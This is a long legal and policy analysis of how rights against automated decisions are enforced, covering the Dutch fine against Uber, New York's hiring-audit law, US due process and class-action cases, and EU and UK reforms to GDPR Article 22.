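The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low. If ratings stayed low, the software removed the drivers permanently, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and it says Uber has since stopped both violations.

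The CNIL explains that these decisions were solely automated because no person took part in them. It therefore did not have to decide how much a human reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated, a harder question that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced in 2023 in a case about drivers accused of fraud. A company that has an employee click "approve" on every suspension could argue that the reasoning behind the Uber fine does not apply to its decisions.

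Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes the facts, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. If Uber can show that people really decided the permanent removals, the most serious part of the finding fails. A court would still have to decide whether a few days without income during a temporary suspension is a "similarly significant" effect.

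Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. If that year was typical, about 630 drivers lost their accounts this way over the five years, and the fine comes to about €1.3 million per driver. But this count leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, who may be far more numerous. The authority has not published its own count, which makes Uber's objection harder to assess.

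When setting a fine under the GDPR, an authority must consider how many people the violation affected and how badly, along with factors such as how long it lasted and whether the company was negligent. The GDPR sets no fixed amount per victim, but the fine must be large enough to deter a company of that size.

### The fine against Uber's turnover

Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land (2026), so the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of turnover was about €1.78 billion. Uber's fine was about 46% of that maximum and 1.85% of turnover, or a little under seven days' revenue.

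The authority based the maximum fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, although the conduct ended in 2022. Uber has grown quickly since then, so the long investigation raised the maximum. This gives a company that expects to grow less reason to drag out a case, but it also makes part of the fine depend on how long the authority took.

### Appeal and collection

Uber has appealed. Under Dutch law, a company can object to the authority itself, then appeal to a district court, and finally to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. It does not have to pay a GDPR fine while an objection or appeal is pending. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, so none of the almost €1.125 billion in fines resulting from the drivers' complaint is final.

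The drivers will get none of the money even if Uber pays the fine in full, because fines go to the state. Paul-Olivier Dehaye founded PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers seek their data. He told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation.

Many announced fines are later reduced or cancelled. According to an analysis from May 2026 cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then. For example, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI, and a court in Luxembourg sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. Companies may still have to pay most of the contested money, since their challenges could fail.

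Collection is especially slow in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. According to Irish press reports in early 2026, the Irish authority had imposed about €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. An Irish court must confirm a fine before the company owes it, and companies usually appeal first.

A company may also try to challenge a binding decision the EDPB has made in its case. WhatsApp sued over one from 2021, but the EU's General Court refused to hear the case. The Court of Justice did not rule on WhatsApp's appeal against that refusal until February 2026, according to the EDPB (2026).

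### How often a complaint leads to a fine

Few complaints get as far as the drivers' did. noyb's *Data Protection Day* calculated from EDPB statistics that an average of 1.3% of cases before EU authorities end in a fine. According to Decision Marketing's *Revealed*, the analysis covers 2018 to 2023 and describes most cases as dragging on for several years before the authority settles or dismisses them. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%. The Dutch authority, which imposed the largest Article 22 fine, had one of the lowest, 0.03%.

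noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and its figure makes the authorities look somewhat less effective than they are. The total includes investigations that nobody complained about. An authority can also help someone without a fine, for example by ordering a company to release her data or by persuading it to do so with a phone call. However, these results cost the company almost nothing, so they give it little reason to check whether its system is lawful before anyone complains.

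Fines varied widely between countries in 2025. The EDPB's table of fines by country lists 2,161, totalling about €1.16 billion. Ireland and France imposed only 88 of these fines, but they accounted for 88% of the money. Slovakia imposed 542, averaging about €865. The Netherlands imposed four, totalling €1.2 million, and the Uber decision the following year was worth almost 700 times that.

The average fine is a poor guide to what a typical company risks. The law firm CMS puts the average publicly known fine at about €2.28 million in its *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), but warns that a few huge fines distort the figure and that the data omit many cases. Outside Ireland and France, the average fine in 2025 was about €69,000.

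Authorities are also getting more work. They registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before. Many authorities received a record number of complaints and think AI may be driving the increase, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*. Unless budgets also grow, each complaint will get less attention. Complaints about automated decisions take more work than most because the authority has to find out how the software operates.

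The EDPB announced that it had adopted draft guidelines in September 2026 to make fines more consistent. They set out five steps for deciding whether to impose one. An authority checks that the breach is one it can fine, that it has identified the right company, and that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors, and finally asks whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A minor breach will generally lead to a reprimand, but for anything more serious there is a "strong presumption" in favour of a fine. If authorities follow the guidelines, a larger share of cases should end in a fine, though the guidelines do not provide more investigators.

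### Earlier fines for automated decisions

Before the Uber case, authorities had imposed only a handful of notable fines involving Article 22, and they were small. In 2021 the Italian authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian food delivery subsidiary, €2.6 million. Foodinho's algorithms scored about 19,000 riders and decided who got work, and the company had no procedure for riders to reach a person or contest the result. Weeks later the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because the company had not explained how its system assigned orders and shifts.

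The first Foodinho fine seems to have had little effect. The authority opened another investigation after a rider died in a crash in Florence and the company's system then deactivated his account with a standard message. It found that Foodinho was still making automated decisions about riders without adequate safeguards, and in November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million.

German authorities have concentrated on credit. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 because its software had rejected a well-paid customer's credit card application and the bank would not tell him why. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 over similar refusals of customers with good credit, after reducing the fine because the company had cooperated. Both companies were fined mainly for failing to explain the decisions. This suggests that authorities find it easier to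 prove that an explanation was missing than that no employee reviewed a decision, since an applicant can show them an unhelpful letter but only the bank knows what its employees did.

These five fines total about €10.9 million, partly for other breaches. The Uber fine is about 76 times that total. It may have raised what companies expect to pay for breaking Article 22, but if a court cuts it heavily, the earlier, much smaller fines will again be the best guide.

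Authorities also enforce Article 22 through orders rather than fines. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Such an order can help customers more than a small fine because it requires the company to change its practice.

### New York's hiring law

To enforce Local Law 144, New York City's regulator depends on complaints from people who cannot tell that the law applies to them. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

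The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit. The notice must tell candidates how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one, so candidates have no right to a human decision.

The rules also cover fewer tools than the law's name suggests. Under the city's definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many can decide for itself that the law does not apply.

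For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some use no such tools and others may have concluded that theirs fall outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

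The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acted mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

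The last comparison is the most damaging because it rules out the explanation that employers were obeying the law. The small number of complaints is less surprising, since a rejected applicant usually gets no reason, does not know whether software was involved and, unlike Uber's drivers, has no colleagues to compare notes with. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts separately. A company might reasonably decide that an unflattering audit would do it more harm than a fine.

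Researchers were able to show how few employers published their audits only because Local Law 144 required employers to do so.

### The 2027 action on recruitment

European authorities will soon investigate candidate screening tools without waiting for complaints. Every year they choose a topic for a coordinated action, and each participating authority asks similar questions of organisations in its own country. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI, as the topic for 2027. The authorities will examine how employers using these tools respect Article 22 and the related right of access.

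It is important to find out how many applicants software rejects before anyone reads their applications. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example of what Article 22 covers, so an employer needs an exception for each of these rejections. Many employers will probably rely on the contract exception. In their 2017 guidelines, regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The action could show how many employers really receive that many, and whether the others can rely on any exception.

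The employer's own records would be the best evidence of whether recruiters ever disagree with the software. They could show how long a reviewer spends on each file and how often she advances a candidate despite a low score. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file and never changes a result is rubber-stamping the software's decisions.

The authorities may also learn more about the companies that sell these tools. If the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores also covers hiring scores, a software supplier could be responsible for rejections by hundreds of employers, and an authority could deal with one company instead of hundreds.

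How much the authorities learn will depend on whether they send questionnaires or open formal investigations. Each authority chooses whether to take part, and voluntary questionnaires drew few replies in the 2025 action on erasure. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will say so in a questionnaire, just as employers in New York could decide that the law did not cover them. In a formal investigation, the authority can demand the records. The reports on the last two actions came out in January and February of the following year, so the findings on recruitment will probably appear in early 2028.

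## How lawsuits enforce these rights

Uber's drivers will probably have to sue to get any compensation. In the United States, which has no general data protection authority, a lawsuit is often the only way to enforce a right against an automated decision. Some claimants ask a judge to apply older law, such as constitutional or contract law, to new software. Others use a statute with a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue without waiting for a regulator.

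### The due process test

Due process binds only the state, so it can help someone who loses a public benefit but not someone whom a bank refuses. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing, and it set out what courts must weigh:

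- Private interest: how much the person stands to lose.
- Risk of error: how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much another safeguard would help.
- Government interest: what that safeguard would cost in money and administration.

Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that automated systems should pass this test quite easily because they promise fewer errors and lower costs. In his view, an agency need only explain in general terms how its software works and show that it has validated the results.

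In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers who mistranslate a policy into code in effect make new rules, without the public notice and comment that American law usually requires. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the code. She wanted agencies to test their software, keep an audit trail of the rules applied in each case, and make hearing officers explain how much they had relied on the computer.

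The two views are compatible, because Coglianese defends software that an agency has properly validated. Most of the agencies that lost in court had not properly validated theirs.

### Teachers' scores and hours of care

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed. The district wanted to dismiss most low-rated teachers. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either. The district also admitted that it could not easily correct one teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everybody, which was expensive and might change other scores.

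The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial but dismissed the others. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets. If the district could not explain the scores, the judge thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from using them to fire teachers. The district settled that October. It agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

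Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state would not explain why and called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula and showed that it had discarded about two thirds of the records meant to support the formula because they contained errors. In 2016 a federal court held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, violating due process. In a class settlement, the state agreed to build a new formula.

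Nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed until 2016, when the state gave the decision to an algorithm. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. It later turned out that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that a contractor had left out a factor for diabetes. However, the claimants won in the state courts on the ground that Citron had suggested, which was that the algorithm was a new rule and the department had adopted it without proper public notice. In 2018 a judge barred the department from using the algorithm until the department followed the correct procedure.

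That remedy was limited, because a state can still adopt a harsh algorithm if it gives proper notice. Arkansas adopted a different assessment system the following year. The Houston and Idaho rulings went further, because better notice alone would not have made Houston's unverifiable scores or Idaho's unreliable formula lawful.

### Why Loomis lost

Police connected Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and gave Loomis six years in prison. Loomis argued that the secret formula violated due process because he could not test its accuracy. He also argued that the score described groups of offenders and not him.

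The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and accepted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. It required future sentencing reports to warn judges of the program's limits, including concerns that it might wrongly rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case.

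The point about checking the answers is weak, because a formula that weighs accurate answers badly can still produce a wrong score. The Houston teachers had the same difficulty and won. The judge's other reasons probably mattered more. A school district that sets out to dismiss people for their scores has trouble denying that the scores decided the outcome, but a judge who lists five factors can always say the software was only one of them. Someone who suspects rubber-stamping will find that claim very hard to disprove.

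### False accusations of fraud

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked. It then sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a lack of response as evidence of fraud. The state demanded repayment with a penalty of four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it found 93% were wrong.

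Under a 2017 settlement, Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. Compensation took longer because it is often difficult to get damages from a state. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for breaches of due process under the state constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, on top of about $21 million it had already refunded.

Australia made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015, its Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income over fortnights and demanded that they repay benefits if the average did not match the income they had reported. Casual workers' incomes often varied, so the average could not show that they had been overpaid. Deanna Amato challenged her debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. The legal ground was simpler than due process, because officials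 may not collect a debt without statutory authority.

The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people. In a class settlement approved in 2021, it accepted that it had to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it paid another A$112 million, or roughly A$290 per person who had paid. A royal commission later exposed how officials had ignored legal warnings. Its evidence led the government to agree in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, which brought compensation closer to the harm people had suffered.

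Dutch groups challenged SyRI in court without waiting for it to accuse anyone falsely. The system linked government records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to flag people for fraud investigations, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because people could neither see nor check how the system picked them. The court declared the SyRI rules non-binding but did not decide whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

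### Why one person rarely sues a company

Without a constitutional claim, someone harmed by a company's software needs a statute or contract to sue under, and a case worth a lawyer's time. Suppose a lender's faulty software puts 10,000 borrowers in the wrong risk group. Each pays 10% interest instead of 7% on a four-year loan of $10,000, and loses about $680. Suppose a claim has an even chance of success, and suing alone costs $20,000. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, costs $1 million.

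| Who sues | Expected award | Cost of suing |
|---|---|---|
| One borrower | $340 | $20,000 |
| All 10,000 as a class, for their losses | $3.4 million | $1 million |
| All 10,000 as a class, for fixed damages of $1,000 each | $5 million | $1 million |

No sensible borrower would sue alone, and the lender knows this. If repairing the software costs $500,000, the lender can therefore save money by doing nothing. Even if 100 borrowers sued separately, it could expect to pay them only $34,000 in total, plus its own legal costs. The threat of a class action makes repairing the software much cheaper than leaving it as it is.

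Damages fixed by statute matter even more when nobody can measure the loss in money. If the lender had only withheld an explanation, the first two awards in the table might fall to zero, while the third would stay at $5 million. Distress poses the same problem, which is why claims under the US Privacy Act so often fail.

For a lawsuit to proceed as a class action, a judge must certify the class, which usually means finding that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. Companies that customise their software for each client can argue that the claims differ too much.

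### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 combines class actions with fixed damages. A company must give notice and get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan. Anyone "aggrieved" can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher, plus legal fees. The act covers data collection and gives no right against automated decisions, but it is the best test of what a strong private right of action does.

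In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The park argued that the boy had suffered no actual injury. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of his rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act was enough to sue. It reasoned that lawmakers had relied on private lawsuits to enforce the act, and that making people wait until someone misused their biometric data would defeat its purpose, because people can't change their thumbprints.

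Facebook users in Illinois sued over a feature that recognised faces in photos. The class had about 6.9 million members, so damages at $1,000 each would have come to $6.9 billion. Facebook offered $550 million, but the judge doubted that this was enough. In 2021 he approved a settlement of $650 million. Almost 1.6 million people claimed and received just under $400 each. Later that year Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates.

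In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a manager who had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a computer sued the hamburger chain. The court ruled 4–3 that the company broke the law with every scan, not only the first. White Castle calculated that it might owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The majority said judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law. In 2024, the legislature limited each person to one recovery. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, about $1,000 per worker.

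### Standing in federal court

Rosenbach would have had more trouble in a federal court. Under the US Constitution, claimants in federal court need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Congress cannot create such an injury just by giving people a right to sue.

A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez on credit because the credit bureau TransUnion had marked him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $60 million to 8,185 people with the same kind of error in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to sue over the false match. The others did not, because nobody had shown that the error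 reached a lender.

Some claims without a provable injury can still go to state courts, which set their own rules on standing. So a company cannot always defeat such a claim by showing that a federal court would dismiss it.

### Credit notices and European damages

American credit law mostly gives refused applicants information rather than money. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which must give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice so that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

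The remedies are much weaker than in Illinois. Most courts hold that applicants cannot sue over a missing notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because Congress left enforcement of that section to regulators in 2003. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for actual losses and punitive damages, but the Act limits punitive damages in a class action to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large lender sent unlawful notices to a million people, each could get at most 50 cents in punitive damages.

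Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and for harm such as distress. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, the CJEU held that claimants must show damage as well as a breach, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. This makes it easier to recover compensation than under the US Privacy Act, but harder than under *Rosenbach*. The sums are small, though. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might compensate a Facebook user who had lost control of scraped data.

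Collective suits are important because individual awards are small. An EU directive that has applied since June 2023 requires member states to let approved organisations sue for groups of consumers. Each state decides whether people must sign up or are included unless they opt out. The Netherlands generally includes Dutch residents automatically, which is one reason it attracts cases such as the foundation's claim over pay at Uber. Where people must sign up, an organisation first has to find thousands of people who may not know that software made decisions about them.

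### Workday and the missing evidence of scoring

American lawsuits over hiring software use discrimination law, because no federal statute gives applicants a right to contest an automated rejection. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. He alleged that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He said that more than 100 employers had rejected him, one of them before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

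Workday answered that employers choose whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed it part of the decision. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, which covers only people who sign up. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

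More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, who switch on and configure the features themselves, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of those who joined. Of the employers in the claimants' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, but applicants described being rejected by or hearing nothing from employers in both groups.

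That comparison shows that many of the claimants' rejections had some other cause, but it does not show that the software was fair. Most job applications fail anyway, so the test is whether older applicants failed more often where the software was on. Workday says the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data disclosed in the case did not include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to let the claims proceed together, most of them will probably end because each would cost more to pursue alone than it could recover.

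### Insurers that promised a doctor

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the industry critic Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In a lawsuit, his estate and other patients allege that their doctors' judgment was replaced by nH Predict, a program that uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient needs. UnitedHealth denies using it to decide coverage.

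The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the patients' seven claims early in the case. The patients had private Medicare plans, and federal law displaces state rules on how such plans decide claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's documents said that its clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The patients may therefore be able to enforce something close to a right to a human decision, although no statute mentioned in their surviving claims grants it. An insurer could remove that right by rewriting its documents.

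The judge also excused the patients from finishing the four-stage Medicare appeals process. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few who got near the end so that no case reached a court. Private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of the denials but won more than 80% of the appeals, according to Potter. Even if insurers had honoured every successful appeal, they would still have kept the savings from about nine in ten denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often.

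In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a wide range of documents on its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients must ask for class certification by 31 December 2026, and the case is not expected to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027.

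Plaintiffs can try to keep a case as a class action by claiming a loss that every customer shares. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for. If the judge accepts this, the court won't have to re-examine thousands of medical decisions. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can block damages claims over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients say UnitedHealth raised this defence too late.

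Customers suing Cigna rely on a similar promise, that a medical director would judge whether treatment was necessary. They allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches without opening the files. The doctors allegedly rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025).

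In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. According to Courthouse News, he found that having an algorithm make a decision and a medical director approve it by pushing a button conflicts with the plan's wording. But three of the six claimants could not sue over PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) explains that a Cigna medical officer swore these three had not received the letter that follows a PxDx denial, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Their lawyers argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of the system, but they could not prove this before seeing Cigna's files.

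Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that the customers seek class certification in late October 2026 and that written arguments end in March 2027. After more than three years, no court had ruled on whether the software in the Workday case or either of the two insurance cases broke the law.

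### Do these suits mainly pay lawyers?

Critics object that class actions enrich lawyers and deter companies from useful, lawful conduct. The lawyers in the Facebook case received $97.5 million, while a typical claimant got less than $400 and most of the class filed no claim. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois. Many Illinois suits have concerned fingerprint clocks at ordinary workplaces, where the employer's only fault may have been a forgotten form. A company facing a potential bill of $17 billion may settle even a weak claim.

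The complaint about fees is less persuasive. The users' lawyers in the Facebook case took 15% of the settlement, but without them the users would almost certainly have received nothing, because no individual could have afforded the case. A company can also avoid liability in Illinois fairly cheaply by getting written consent. The damages are meant to deter companies, so it is not obviously a failure of the law when a company drops a feature because it will not ask for consent.

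Critics are right that damages per scan deter too much, because how often a worker clocks in is a poor measure of the harm to her. A legislature can deal with this by setting damages per person, capping them for small firms, or giving companies a short time to correct a missing form. Abolishing the private right of action goes much further. Workers cannot sue under California's 2026 workplace law, so they will depend on public officials to enforce it, much as job applicants in New York City do.

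## How rights are cut back after they are won

In 2024, the Illinois legislature kept the state's private right of action but reduced how much a person could win. Lawmakers can also limit a right without abolishing it by rewriting its text, postponing its start date, or overriding it from a higher level of government.

### The Commission's version of Article 22

For four weeks in autumn 2025, the European Commission collected views on its plans to simplify digital law. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November, five weeks after the consultation closed, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

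The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The first would have replaced the opening words, which give people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under one of the three existing exceptions. The second would have loosened the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The safeguards would have stayed, so a refused applicant could still have asked for human intervention.

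The Commission justified the amendments on grounds of legal certainty. The recital explaining them, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), presents both as clarifications. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that they would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The group expects that automation would become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Trade unions had similar worries. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package would weaken workers' data rights.

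The new opening words matter less than EDRi suggests, because the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and a rule that allows decisions "only where" an exception applies forbids the same decisions. The change to the contract exception is much more serious. Suppose an employer receives 40 applications for a job, which a recruiter could read in an afternoon. Today the employer would struggle to show that it needs software to reject anyone. Under the Commission's text, the fact that a recruiter could do the work would no longer be enough to rule out automated rejections. The recital would still require the employer to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but not to compare them with a recruiter.

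### The member states drop the change, then bring part of it back

On 20 February 2026 Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, circulated a compromise among the member states that removed the Commission's changes to Article 22. Cyprus gave no reason in the text. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the removal to concerns raised by civil society, academics and data protection authorities. EDRi had campaigned against the changes, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the timing fits, since the EU's data protection authorities had delivered a joint opinion on the package ten days earlier. Some governments were also cautious. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) shows that Germany, in written comments in March, asked for simpler rules for small firms while keeping the GDPR's level of protection.

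The deletion lasted three months. A third compromise, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, rewrote Article 22 again but kept the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, points out that the looser contract test had moved from the article to a recital. He supports the reform and regrets the move, because a recital is not binding by itself. The recital could still help a company a good deal, and a bank's lawyers would quote it, because the CJEU used a recital in the *SCHUFA* case to decide what counts as a decision.

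Business groups disliked the compromises for the opposite reason to EDRi. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. The member states were due to agree their position in late June, but Germany and seven others asked for more time. The Czech technology association AAVIT welcomed the postponement in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

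The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the changes, so the May wording of that article is the best guide to what governments want. Changes that governments drop can also return. In June, Barczentewicz reported that the member states had deleted a proposed article that would have made it easier to use personal data for AI. By October it was back under a new number, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

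Parliament has been more protective so far. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the joint draft of 25 June, from the two committees sharing the file, largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. The joint draft can still be amended. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament paused its negotiations because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Article 22 stays as it was in 2018 until Parliament has a position.

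### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative members of parliament recommended removing Article 22 from the UK's version of the GDPR, arguing that it made automating routine processes costly and impractical. When the government consulted on the idea, the UK's data protection authority and most of those who responded on the point opposed it. Ministers then decided to rewrite the article instead. Their bill fell when an election was called in 2024, but the new Labour government revived most of it as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's provisions on automated decisions have been in force since 5 February 2026.

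Under the old article, an organisation needed a contract, a law or explicit consent before it let software decide alone. Now it can usually rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. But Article 22C requires it to tell people about significant decisions software has made about them, and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps the old restrictions mainly for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

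Suppose a London bank's software refuses a woman a loan. Before February, the bank had to qualify for an exception for that decision to be lawful, even if she never complained. Now the decision can be lawful without an exception, and the bank doesn't have to involve a person unless she asks. She loses little from this change if she is willing to contest the refusal, but a good deal if she would have relied on a regulator to notice that the bank had no exception.

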